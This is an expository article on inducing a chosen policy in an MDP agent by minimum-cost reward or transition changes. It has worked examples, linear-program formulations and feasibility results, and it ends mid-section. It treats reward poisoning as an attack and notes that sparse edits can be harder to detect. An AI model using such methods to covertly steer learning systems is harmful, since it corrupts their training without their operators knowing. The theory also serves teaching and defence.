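# Changing Rewards at Minimal Cost to Make an Agent Adopt a Chosen Policy

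## What does it mean to induce a policy by changing rewards?

Inducing a policy by changing rewards is a problem in the theory of sequential decisions. A designer wants an agent to behave in a particular way but cannot give it orders. The designer can only change the rewards that the agent pursues, and every change has a cost. The task is to find the lowest-cost change that makes the desired behaviour the agent's best choice.

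A teacher whose student is careless with homework can offer gold stars for problems solved correctly. The teacher has a limited number of stars, and the student will weigh them against the effort of the work. If the teacher offers too few stars, or gives them for the wrong step, the student will carry on as before. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives this example, along with parents who allow more television to a child who comes home after school and firms that discount their products to win a purchase. In each case the incentive adds to preferences the agent already has, so its size matters as well as which behavior it rewards.

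### The agent's decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, a reward for each step and, usually, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example with two states, A and B. The agent can stay in its current state, which earns 1, or move to the other state, which earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

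A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. "Always stay" and "stay in A, move in B" are two policies here. The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted reward from following it from then on. Always staying has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A Q value is the expected discounted reward from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. An agent that moves once and then always stays gets 0 now and 0.9 × 10 later, so the Q value of moving is 9, compared with 10 for staying. A policy is optimal if no action in any state has a higher Q value than the action the policy picks, so always staying is optimal.

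Values and Q values describe a policy from one state at a time. To rate a whole policy with a single number, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, use its score, which they build from its occupancy, meaning how often the policy visits each state:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s), \qquad \rho(\pi) = \sum_s \mu^{\pi}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s)).$$

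Suppose the agent starts in B and follows "stay in A, move in B". It spends one step in B and all later steps in A, which gives an occupancy of 0.1 for B and 0.9 for A. The score is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Rakhsha and colleagues also cover agents that maximize long-run average reward without discounting. For such an agent, the single step in B does not affect the average, so the occupancy of A and the score are both 1. Their results assume that every policy visits every state with positive frequency. The two-state example violates that assumption because an agent that starts in A and always stays never visits B, so changing the rewards in B cannot affect that policy's score.

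### The designer's problem

Write $R$ for the original rewards, $R'$ for the altered ones and $\pi^{\dagger}$ for the target policy, the one the designer wants the agent to adopt. In its basic form the designer's problem is

$$\min_{R'} \;\|R' - R\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \{\pi^{\dagger}\} = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \rho(\pi; R').$$

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the overall size of the change. The constraint contains the agent's optimisation problem. The designer picks $R'$, the agent finds its best policy under $R'$, and $R'$ is acceptable only if that policy is the target. Nested problems like this, called bilevel problems, can be very hard because checking each candidate means solving the inner problem again. When the target is a single specified policy, most of this difficulty disappears because a list of linear inequalities can replace the agent's optimisation.

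The braces around $\pi^{\dagger}$ mean that the target must be the only optimal policy. If another policy tied with it, the agent might pick that one. But if the target only has to be strictly better, a minimum-cost change may not exist, because the designer could always reduce the cost by making the target's lead slightly smaller. The usual remedy is to require a fixed margin, ε. Ma and colleagues require the Q value of the target's action to exceed that of every other action by at least ε in every state. Rakhsha and colleagues require the target's score to exceed the score of every other policy by at least ε. The same ε means different things in the two versions, because a wrong action in a rarely visited state can have a much lower Q value and still barely affect the score.

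Suppose the designer of the two-state example wants the agent to move at every step, and wants the Q value of moving to exceed that of staying by at least 1. Ma and colleagues computed the smallest change that achieves this under the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares). It lowers both rewards for staying from 1 to 0 and raises both rewards for moving from 0 to 1. Four rewards change by 1 each, so the cost is the square root of 4, or 2. Under the new rewards, moving has a Q value of 10 and staying has a Q value of 9.

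### Four choices that separate the versions

Published versions of the problem differ in the measure of cost, the designer's goal, what the designer may change and how the agent behaves.

Even in the two-state example, the reward change with the lowest cost can depend on how cost is measured. A bonus of 2 for every move would also produce a margin of 1, and so would a fine of 2 for every stay.

| Change made in both states | Sum of changes | Euclidean norm | Largest change | Discounted bonuses paid |
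|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying −1, moving +1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Moving +2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 20 |
| Staying −2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 0 |

The three changes are equal in plain sum, but spreading the alteration out makes it smaller by both the Euclidean norm and the largest single change. A designer who pays in real money would choose the fine, because an agent that always moves never incurs it. Zhang and Parkes's companion paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), allows only incentives that contain no punishments and whose expected discounted total, when the agent follows the target policy, stays within a spending limit. This rule would leave only the bonus in the middle row. When the agent is still learning, the designer has to keep intervening, so Rakhsha and colleagues add up the alterations over time.

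The designer may want to induce one named policy, any policy from an acceptable set, or whichever policy brings the designer the most value. The teacher usually has the last aim, since many study habits would be welcome and the teacher does not know in advance which of them the available stars can induce. Finding the most valuable policy is also much harder than inducing a named one. Zhang and Parkes proved that it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases efficiently, whereas inducing a single named policy requires only a linear program, a routine kind of optimisation.

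Papers differ in what they let the designer change. Zhang and Parkes attach payments to states, so the agent collects the same payment in a state whichever action it takes. Ma and colleagues let the designer change any reward in a set of recorded experience, but not the states or actions. Rakhsha and colleagues let the designer change the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. Their example is inventory management, where market supply and demand drive the transitions, which a designer may find easier to influence than the rewards.

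The results depend heavily on what is assumed about the agent. The agent in Zhang and Parkes's work is a planner that adds the incentive to its own rewards and finds the best policy for the sum. It is also "myopically rational", meaning that it ignores how its behavior today might change the incentives offered tomorrow. A student who slacks off in the hope of being offered more stars violates this assumption. Zhang and Parkes expect mild violations of their assumptions to do little harm, as when an agent can almost plan or has almost constant preferences. The agent in Ma and colleagues' work starts out knowing nothing, estimates an MDP from recorded data, and then plans as if the estimate were true. Rakhsha and colleagues treat both a planner and an agent that learns by trial and error as it acts. The learning agent may never settle on a fixed policy, so for that case they replace the optimality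 constraint with the goal of a low share of steps on which the agent departs from the target.

Papers also differ in what they assume the designer knows. Ma and colleagues assume the designer knows the full data set and the agent's learning method, and Rakhsha and colleagues assume the designer knows the original MDP. These assumptions are plausible for someone who runs the simulator, but much less so for a teacher. Zhang and Parkes, who had human agents in mind, treat known rewards mainly as a step towards the case where the designer must infer them.

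### Where the problem came from

The underlying mathematics, inverse optimisation, is older than its use on MDPs. It looks for the smallest change in costs that would make a given solution the best one. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, gave the subject a unified treatment and credited Burton and Toint's 1992 work on shortest paths with starting the interest among mathematical programmers. That work came out of attempts to reconstruct how fast seismic waves travel. In one of Ahuja and Orlin's applications, a planner designs road tolls. Drivers choose the routes that are best for themselves, and the resulting traffic can be worse overall than a pattern the planner could draw up. Tolls can make drivers choose the planner's pattern, and the planner may want to minimise either the total toll or the highest toll on any one road, which are two of the cost columns in the table above.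 *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) still states the basic problem in this form, as a search for the parameters nearest to a reference point that make a given solution optimal.

In economics, principal–agent theory studies how one party, such as an employer, can write a contract that aligns a worker's interests with its own. Much of the difficulty comes from actions the employer cannot see. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), which first appeared in 2003, studies an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game and can only promise the players non-negative payments, some of which may never have to be made.

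Zhang and Parkes applied these ideas to sequential decisions in 2008. They used the term policy teaching for influencing an agent in an MDP with limited incentives, and presented it as one case of environment design. While much research in artificial intelligence designs an agent for a fixed environment, environment design alters the surroundings of an agent the designer cannot change, such as a person or a robot with fixed hardware. Zhang, Chen and Parkes set out the general framework in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, using the example of a website that depends on its users for content. The site is the environment, and the users' tastes and free time are the parameters of the agent model. The owner wants people to stay and contribute, and can add, remove or move parts of the page within limits set by the template. Unlike the employer in principal–agent theory,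 the owner can see most of what the users do and deals with them repeatedly, and so has a chance to learn their preferences. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) returned to the problem of inducing one specified policy and tested their methods on a simulated advertising network.

Ma and colleagues reached nearly the same optimisation problem in 2019 through computer security. Their designer is an attacker who corrupts the rewards a learner trains on, a practice known as reward poisoning, and the cost measures how far the corrupted rewards stray from the true ones. Rakhsha and colleagues, who want the change to be small enough to escape notice, observe that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to teaching, with the adversary as the teacher. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that its methods could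 also help a teacher who wants an agent to learn the optimal policy quickly. A theorem about the lowest-cost attack therefore usually applies to teaching too, provided the attacker and the teacher face the same limits. Their limits often differ, since a teacher may be unable to use punishments that an attacker has no reason to avoid. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies when such attacks can succeed in linear MDPs, a class that also covers large problems, and its tests include an attack meant to make a simulated running robot run backwards.

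### Three neighbouring problems

Reward shaping also changes rewards, but it aims to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that the optimal policy stays the same when the reward added to each transition is a difference in some potential, a number attached to each state, and that any other kind of addition can change the optimal policy in some MDP. Ma and colleagues tried potential-based shaping on the two-state example. The rewards became 0 for staying and −1 for moving, staying remained optimal, and the standard planning algorithm reached its answer in one iteration. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make the agent prefer moving, however large the added rewards are.

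Reward design, as researchers now use the term, is closer to this problem, but it does not aim to keep the change in rewards small. *RDA* (2026) defines it as choosing a reward function whose learnt policy fits an instruction, such as a text or a video. The definition includes no original reward for the new one to stay close to.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell stressed that many reward functions fit the same policy, and suggested heuristics for choosing among them. Any sensible choice may be enough for a machine to imitate an expert, but not for a designer who must add an incentive to whatever the agent really wants. In Zhang and Parkes's example of a car buyer, a reward function with the right shape but the wrong scale could imply that a five-dollar discount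 would change the buyer's mind.

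## How is the cheapest reward change computed?

If the target is a single policy and the designer knows the agent's rewards and the transition probabilities, the designer can find the minimum-cost reward change by solving one convex program. A convex program minimises a bowl-shaped function over a region with no dents, so a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall. Unlike most bilevel problems, this one is convex, because the designer already knows which policy the agent's optimisation must produce.

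### Removing the agent's maximum

The Q values of an agent that plans optimally satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R'(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{b} Q(S_{\text{next}},b)\bigr].$$

$S_{\text{next}}$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over its possible values. The maximum means that the agent takes the best available action from then on. Because of the maximum, a solver that handles only linear constraints cannot use the equation as it stands. As the designer varies the rewards, the best action in some state can switch, and the Q values follow a different formula after each switch.

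Ma and colleagues get rid of the maximum in two steps. They first put the target's action in its place:

$$Q(s,a) = R'(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(S_{\text{next}},\pi^{\dagger}(S_{\text{next}}))\bigr].$$

This equation is linear in the rewards and the Q values. On its own it only describes an agent that takes action $a$ once and then follows the target, whether or not that is wise. The second step makes it wise, by requiring the target's action to win in every state:

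$$Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a \ne \pi^{\dagger}(s).$$

If these inequalities hold, the target policy's action attains the maximum in every state, so the simplified equation is the same as the Bellman equation. Conversely, any rewards that make the target policy optimal by a Q-value margin of ε satisfy both sets of constraints, so the substitution loses no solutions.

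With |S| states and |A| actions, this leaves |S||A| linear equations and |S|(|A| − 1) linear inequalities. The cost is a norm, so it is convex. If the designer measures the cost as the total size of the changes or the size of the largest one, the problem is a linear program. Under the Euclidean norm, it is a least-squares problem with linear constraints. Standard software finds the global optimum in both cases, and Ma and colleagues used a general-purpose package.

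Geometrically, a table of Q values is a point in a space with |S||A| dimensions, and the inequalities define a flat-sided region that Ma and colleagues call the ε-robust target Q polytope. They prove that reward functions and tables of optimal Q values correspond one to one, so a designer can start from the Q values. Every point in the polytope corresponds to rewards that induce the target policy, and the program searches for the point whose rewards are closest to the original ones.

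### The two-state example in full

In the two-state example from Ma and colleagues, staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer wants the agent to move at every step, with a Q-value margin of 1. The new rewards for moving out of A and B are $m_A$ and $m_B$, and the new rewards for staying are $k_A$ and $k_B$.

An agent that always moves alternates between the two states. Starting from A it collects $m_A$, then $0.9\,m_B$, then $0.81\,m_A$, and so on, which adds up to

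$$V_A = \frac{m_A + 0.9\,m_B}{1 - 0.81} = \frac{m_A + 0.9\,m_B}{0.19}.$$

If the agent instead stays in A once and moves from then on, it gets $k_A + 0.9\,V_A$. Moving therefore beats staying by $0.1\,V_A - k_A$, and this lead has to be at least 1. State B gives the mirror image, so the two constraints are

$$\frac{10\,m_A + 9\,m_B}{19} - k_A \ge 1, \qquad \frac{9\,m_A + 10\,m_B}{19} - k_B \ge 1.$$

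In each state, a weighted average of the two moving rewards has to exceed the staying reward by 1. Under the original rewards, the average is 1 below the staying reward in both states, so it is 2 too low.

Adding the constraints gives $m_A + m_B - k_A - k_B \ge 2$, but the original rewards give −2. The four rewards must therefore shift by at least 4 in total, counting increases for moving and decreases for staying. Four numbers that add up to 4 have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the lowest-cost candidate raises both moving rewards by 1 and lowers both staying rewards by 1. The reward is then 1 for moving and 0 for staying, which satisfies both constraints with equality. The cost is √4 = 2, and every other change that satisfies the constraints has a higher cost.

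This matches the answer from Ma and colleagues' solver. They also ran value iteration on the altered rewards. This planning method applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the Q values settle, and here they settled exactly on the boundary of the polytope. A minimal-cost change will normally end on the boundary, since going further in would add cost and gain nothing that the designer asked for.

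### What the margin does

If the margin in the example is ε instead of 1, each constraint is short by 1 + ε, each reward changes by (1 + ε)/2, and the cost is 1 + ε. Half of the example's cost of 2 therefore comes from overturning the agent's preference for staying, and the other half from the margin. A designer who accepts a margin of 0.01 could get the same behaviour at a cost of 1.01.

With no margin, the cheapest change sets all four rewards to 0.5 and costs 1. But then every policy is worth 5 and the agent has no reason to move. Any cost above 1 is enough to make moving the only optimal policy, but a cost of exactly 1 is not, so no cheapest change exists. The set of acceptable rewards is open, meaning that it excludes its boundary, where the minimum would lie. A fixed ε replaces it with a slightly smaller closed set, which includes its boundary. Ma and colleagues point out that the program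 then requires more than uniqueness and may return a more costly change than uniqueness alone would need.

The program does not determine how large the margin ε should be. ε is measured in the same units as the rewards, so a margin of 1 is large in this example but would be trivial if the reward for staying were 1,000. A larger margin protects against larger errors in the agent's Q-value estimates. If every estimate is off by less than ε/2, the target policy's action still has the highest estimated Q value.

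### Designers who can only fine or only pay

The cheapest change in the example both rewards moving and penalises staying. Many designers can do only one of these. This restriction adds a linear constraint, so the problem stays convex.

If the designer may only lower the rewards for staying, the moving rewards remain at 0 and the constraints reduce to $k_A \le -1$ and $k_B \le -1$. Both staying rewards drop from 1 to −1, at a Euclidean cost of √8 ≈ 2.83. Always moving is now worth 0, and staying once before moving forever is worth −1, so the difference equals the required margin.

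This is a non-target-only change, since it leaves the rewards for the target's own actions alone, and it hardly needs a solver. Because those rewards stay the same, so does the value of following the target. Lowering the reward for another action therefore lowers that action's Q value by the same amount and affects no other comparison. The designer can take the other actions one at a time and lower each one's reward by its lead over the target's action plus the margin, or leave it alone if that sum is negative. In the example, staying leads by 1 and the margin is 1, which gives the fine of 2. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, the shorter conference paper behind their later article, proved the matching formula for score margins and noted that the answer is the same whichever norm the designer uses. In their simulations, the unrestricted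 change could be much smaller.

Now take a designer who can only pay for moves and who counts the discounted payments. The staying rewards remain at 1, so the constraint for A becomes

$$\frac{10\,m_A + 9\,m_B}{19} \ge 2.$$

The payments to an agent that starts in A and always moves are worth $(m_A + 0.9\,m_B)/0.19$, which is exactly ten times the left-hand side, so no scheme of bonuses can cost less than 20. A bonus of 2 for every move costs exactly 20, because 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20.

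The total added reward is ten times the bonus because an agent that stays once still gets all the bonuses, only one step later. The delay reduces the value of the stream by a tenth, from 20 to 18, and this loss of 2 is the whole incentive not to stay. One unit offsets the reward the agent gives up by not staying, and the other is the margin. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay would reduce the stream's value by only a hundredth, so the same incentive would require bonuses worth 200.

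The designer has some freedom over which moves earn a bonus. The even bonus of 2 costs 20 from either state. A bonus of about 4.22 for each move out of B, with nothing for moves out of A, also induces the target, and it costs 20 if the agent starts in A and about 22.2 if it starts in B.

### How the cost measure shapes the answer

If the designer adds up the absolute changes, the minimum in the two-state example is 4, and many solutions reach it. These include swapping the rewards, imposing two fines of 2, giving two bonuses of 2, and raising the reward for moving out of B by 3.8 while lowering the reward for staying in A by 0.2. If the designer counts only the largest change, the minimum is 1, because four changes that total at least 4 cannot all be smaller than 1. Only swapping the rewards reaches this minimum.

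The same tendencies are clearer in larger problems. Under the sum, a unit of change adds the same amount to the total wherever it is made, so it is best to put all of it where it most influences the agent's choice. The result is usually sparse, with most rewards untouched. The Euclidean norm penalizes large changes disproportionately, since doubling a change quadruples its square, so minimizing it spreads small changes over every reward that helps. When only the largest change counts, the designer can alter all the other rewards by up to that amount with no added penalty.

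Ma and colleagues tested the sum and the Euclidean norm on a small maze. The agent receives a reward of −1 for entering an ordinary cell, −10 for entering a grey cell, and 2 for reaching the goal, where it then stays and receives nothing more. The best route avoids the grey cells. The designer wants the agent to take a shorter route that crosses two of them, with a Q-value margin of 0.1.

When the cost was the Euclidean norm of the changes, the solver raised rewards along the target route and lowered them along the old one, with larger changes near the start. It also raised one reward at the goal by about 2.14. The total cost was 2.64, compared with a norm of 21.61 for the original rewards. When the cost was the sum of the changes, the solver only added 3.27 to the reward for "go up" at the goal, the action the target policy happened to specify there. An agent at the goal can now collect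 that bonus at every step forever, so getting there sooner outweighs two penalties of 10.

Both changes induce the same policy, but the second is small only because the norm counts each altered entry once. A designer who had to pay the bonus would pay it at every step after the agent arrived, so the sum of the changes can be very different from the total paid. The sum is better suited to a designer whose burden is making each edit, and Ma and colleagues argue that sparse changes can be easier to make and harder to detect.

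The other tests showed the same pattern, though it was less extreme. In a second maze, which had two goals, minimizing the sum of absolute changes altered 12 of 124 rewards. In a simulated vehicle with 400 recorded rewards, it altered 10, while the Euclidean solution made very small changes throughout the record.

### The linear program for payments

For a designer who does spend money, Zhang and Parkes reached a linear program by another route. Their agent's rewards depend only on the state, and so do the designer's payments. They start from a theorem of Ng and Russell, whose *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Let $P_{\pi}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy, and $P_a$ the matrix when it takes action $a$ in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when

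$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

In the formula, the product $(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R$ is the list of state values under the policy. Multiplying it by $P_{\pi}$ gives the expected value of the next state when the agent follows the policy, and multiplying it by $P_a$ gives the same for action $a$. The current reward cancels because the agent receives it whichever action it takes. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one any other action leads to. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the theorem matters because it makes it possible to use linear programming to search among the many reward functions that fit a policy.

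Ng and Russell wanted to explain behaviour. Zhang and Parkes apply the condition to the behaviour the designer would like to see, and to the sum of the agent's own rewards $R$ and the payments $\Delta$:

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{\Delta}\quad & V_{\Delta}(\text{start}) \\ \text{subject to}\quad & (P_{\pi^{\dagger}} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi^{\dagger}})^{-1}(R + \Delta) \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every non-target action } a, \\ & \Delta(s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every state } s, \qquad V_{\Delta}(\text{start}) \le D_{\max}. \end{aligned}$$

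Here $V_{\Delta}(\text{start})$ is the expected discounted total of the payments under the target. The last line is Zhang and Parkes's rule that an incentive is admissible only if it contains no punishments and stays within the spending limit, $D_{\max}$. The objective and all the constraints are linear in the payments. If the program has no solution, no admissible incentive can induce the target with that margin. The limit may be too low, which the designer can test by removing it and computing the cost of the cheapest scheme. Or no payments of this kind may work, however large, since payments tied to states alone cannot induce every policy.

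The inequalities serve the same purpose as those of Ma and colleagues but differ slightly in scale. Zhang and Parkes apply their margin ε to the expected value of the next state before discounting, so the margin in Q values is γε. With a discount factor of 0.9, their margin of 1 is a Q-value margin of 0.9. They also note that the method works for payments for particular actions in particular states, as in the two-state example.

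### Comparing the target only with its neighbours

The third form uses scores, which weight each state's reward by its occupancy. If the designer cannot alter the transitions, the occupancies are fixed, so requiring the target to outscore another policy by at least ε gives a linear inequality in the rewards. But every other policy adds an inequality, and an MDP has |A| to the power |S| policies. With two actions and 100 states, that makes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inequalities.

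Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the designer can ignore nearly all of them. It is enough for the target to outscore its neighbour policies, which differ from it in exactly one state. There are |S|(|A| − 1) of these, or 100 in the same case. Their proof assumes that every policy visits every state with positive frequency, and it begins with an identity that connects scores to Q values:

$$\rho(\pi^{\dagger}) - \rho(\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}) = \mu^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}}(s)\,\bigl[\,Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

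The notation $\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}$ stands for the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target. The gap in score between the two policies equals the gap in the target's Q values times the neighbour's occupancy of $s$.

If the target outscores every neighbour by at least ε, then because the occupancies are positive, the identity implies that the target's action has the highest Q value in every state, so the target is the only optimal policy. Consider a policy that differs from the target in several states. Since the target is better, in at least one of those states the agent would raise its expected reward by taking the target's action once and then following the old policy. Making that switch permanent gives a policy that scores at least as well as the old one and differs from the target in one fewer state. Repeating this step leads to a policy with a single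 difference, which is a neighbour. Every other policy therefore scores no higher than some neighbour, and so at least ε below the target.

The two-state example can check the identity if a coin flip decides where the agent starts, so that every policy visits both states. After the rewards are swapped, the target policy of always moving earns 1 at every step and scores 1. The neighbour that stays in A and moves in B has an occupancy of 0.95 in A, where it earns nothing, and 0.05 in B, where it earns 1, so it scores 0.05. The gap between the two scores is 0.95, which equals the occupancy of 0.95 times the Q-value margin of 1. The other neighbour also scores 0.05 by symmetry. Always staying differs from the target in both states and scores 0, so comparing the target with it adds nothing.

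If the margin only has to be positive, the Q-value constraints and the neighbour constraints allow the same rewards. With a fixed margin they differ, because a score margin of ε requires a Q-value margin of ε divided by the neighbour's occupancy of the state in question. If that occupancy is 0.01, a score margin of 0.1 requires the target's action to lead by 10 in Q value. A designer who requires a score margin may therefore have to make large reward changes to secure states where the agent spends little time, whereas a Q-value margin is the same in every state.

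### How long the computation takes

Rakhsha and colleagues timed their programs on a chain of states in which the agent can go left or right. The chosen move succeeds nine times in ten, and otherwise the agent lands in a random state. The target is always to go right. Their later article gives these average times in seconds:

| What the designer may change | 4 states | 50 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
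| Rewards only | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Transitions only | 3.09 | 46.02 | 126.97 |
| Rewards and transitions | 8.35 | 116.01 | 273.20 |
| Rewards and transitions, but not for the target's own actions | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.27 |

The problems in the two slow rows are not convex. When the designer can alter the transitions, the occupancies become unknowns too, and the constraints multiply unknowns by one another. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore used a heuristic that solves an easier, restricted problem many times and keeps the lowest-cost result, so even after four and a half minutes the designer has only an approximate answer. Forbidding changes to the target's own actions makes the problem convex again and reduces the time to about a second.

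The conference paper has separate timings for the reward-only problem. The general program took 0.011 seconds with 4 states and 0.83 seconds with 100. The formula for non-target-only changes took 0.0003 seconds with 4 states and 0.62 seconds with 100. The formula saves only about a quarter of the time on the longer chain, probably because both methods need the occupancies of every neighbour policy, and computing them for 100 states likely takes longer than the optimisation itself.

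These are small problems with two actions, and the reward-only program took more than four times as long with 100 states as with 50. All three forms of the program also require the designer to list every state individually. This is feasible for a maze or a short chain, but not for an agent that faces millions of states, however fast the solver is.

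## Which policies can be induced, and what is the least it can cost?

A designer who can set a separate reward for every action in every state can make any deterministic policy the agent's only optimal policy. Some policies cannot be induced when the designer can adjust fewer rewards, has a limited budget, or faces an agent that can represent only certain kinds of reward. For policies that can be induced, theorems give upper and lower limits on the cost, and the designer can calculate these limits before solving the full problem.

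### A reward function for every deterministic policy

The simplest construction, which Zhang and Parkes mention in a footnote, gives the agent a reward of ε whenever it takes the target policy's action and zero otherwise. An agent that follows the target receives ε at every step, the most any policy can receive, so the target is worth ε/(1 − γ) in every state. Departing once loses ε at that step but doesn't reduce the value of what follows, because every state is worth the same. The target's action therefore has a Q-value exactly ε higher than any other action's in every state. This holds in every finite MDP because the argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

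Ma and colleagues prove the same result by first choosing the Q values, ε for the target policy's action and 0 for every other action, and then using the Bellman equation to find the rewards that produce them. These rewards are (1 − γ)ε for the target policy's action and −γε for the others. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a margin ε of 1, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9, which equal 1 and 0 minus 0.9. Subtracting the same amount from every reward never changes which policy is best, so the two constructions are equivalent.

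Because the construction ignores the original rewards, it can cost far more than necessary. In the two-state example, it happens to give the minimum-cost change, with a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying. If all the original rewards had been 500 higher, the minimum cost would still be 2, but replacing them with 1 and 0 would cost about 1,000.

### Payments tied to states

When rewards depend only on the state, the agent compares actions only by the value of the state that comes next. As a result, the designer cannot make half the policies in the two-state world strictly better than the alternatives. Let V(A) and V(B) be the values of the two states under the target policy. For the agent to strictly prefer staying in both states, V(A) would have to be both greater and less than V(B), so no reward function can induce "always stay" as a strict preference. "Always move" fails for the same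 reason, with the inequalities reversed. The other two policies, which go to one state and stay there, only require that state to have the higher value, and the designer can ensure this with a large enough bonus there.

Zhang and Parkes give the example of "always stay" and point out that payments for particular actions remove the obstacle. The same reasoning applies to larger problems, where an agent with a strict preference has to make the same choice in any two states that offer the same options for next-state probabilities.

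*Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) describes a less obvious case on a two-by-two grid. The agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is, and its goal is the lower-right cell. The teacher wants it to take a circular route, going up from the lower-left cell even though the goal is directly to the right. The agent will follow the route rather than stand still only if each cell has a higher value than the one before, so the upper-left cell must have a lower value than the goal. But then an agent in the lower-left cell would rather go right, so no rewards for states can produce the circular route. The teacher in the paper induced it by changing the transition probabilities instead.

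### Spending limits and bans on punishment

Zhang and Parkes ban punishments and limit spending, but neither rule alone makes a policy impossible to induce. If a working scheme includes fines, the designer can add the same amount to the payment at every step until all the payments are positive, without changing the agent's preferences. If a working scheme is too expensive, the designer can subtract the same amount at every step until the total is within the limit. But adding payments raises spending, and subtracting them can introduce fines, so the two rules together can exclude a policy that either alone would allow. This argument assumes that the agent cannot leave, whereas a real person might quit a scheme that charged them at every step.

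In the two-state example, a designer who can only pay for moves must spend 10(1 + ε) to get a Q-value margin of ε. A spending limit of 15 therefore allows a margin of at most 0.5, and with a limit of 10 or less the designer cannot make moving strictly better.

### Random targets and states the agent never visits

Suppose the designer wants the agent to toss a coin between staying and moving. An agent that maximises expected reward can randomise only between actions that tie for the highest Q value, and it would earn just as much by always choosing one of them. A random policy can therefore be optimal, but never the only optimal policy.

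The result is different for an agent that does not always choose the action with the highest estimated value. The learner in Rabinovich and colleagues' experiments chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. In principle, a designer could make such an agent adopt a chosen mixture of actions by adjusting the gaps between their Q values.

Score margins also depend on Rakhsha and colleagues' assumption that every policy visits every state. Without it, an agent that starts in A and never reaches B would score the same with "always stay" as with "stay in A, move in B" under every reward function, so the designer could not make either policy score higher than the other. A Q-value margin does not need the assumption, because it compares actions in B even if the agent never gets there.

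Ma and colleagues assume a different kind of coverage, in which the recorded experience their agent learns from includes every action in every state at least once. If an action were missing, the agent would have no reward estimate for it, and the designer would have no recorded reward to edit.

### Agents that fit a restricted kind of reward

Linear-quadratic control is a standard model for steering vehicles and other machines. The state is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, and the action is a list of forces. The next state is a linear function of both, plus noise. The agent minimises a loss that is quadratic in the state and the action, so its reward is the negative of that loss. The best policy always has the form

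$$a = Ks + k,$$

where the matrix $K$ sets how strongly the agent responds to its state and $k$ is a constant push.

No change of rewards can induce a nonlinear policy in such an agent, and many linear policies cannot be induced either. Ma and colleagues show that the designer can induce a pair $(K, k)$ only if it comes from solving the Riccati equation, which determines the best control, for some permissible loss. A loss is permissible if its quadratic state term never rewards larger deviations and it always penalises effort. The agent fits a loss of this form to whatever rewards are in the data, so however the designer edits them, the agent ends up with the best policy for some permissible loss.

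A vehicle on a line shows what this excludes. A push $a$ moves the vehicle from position $s$ to $s + a$. The agent's future loss is a bowl-shaped function of the next position, and its loss from effort is lowest when it does not push. The best push therefore lies between zero and the push that would minimize future loss. This makes $K$ a number between −1 and 0, so at each step the vehicle covers some fraction of the distance to its resting point. The designer can choose the resting point and the fraction, but cannot make the vehicle move away from the resting point or overshoot it at every step.

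For a simulated vehicle moving in two dimensions, Ma and colleagues ensured that the target policy was feasible by deriving it from a loss. The original policy drove the vehicle to the origin. They moved the centre of the loss one unit away, solved the Riccati equation, and used the resulting policy as the target. Its $K$ was almost identical to the original, while one entry of $k$ went from about 0 to 1.35. The reward changes that induced this policy had a Euclidean norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the 400 recorded rewards. The true minimum may be even lower, because they solved a stricter, convex version of a problem that is hard to solve exactly.

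The same difficulty affects agents whose rewards must be a linear function of given features, or must stay within fixed bounds.

### A cost estimate from the worst shortfall

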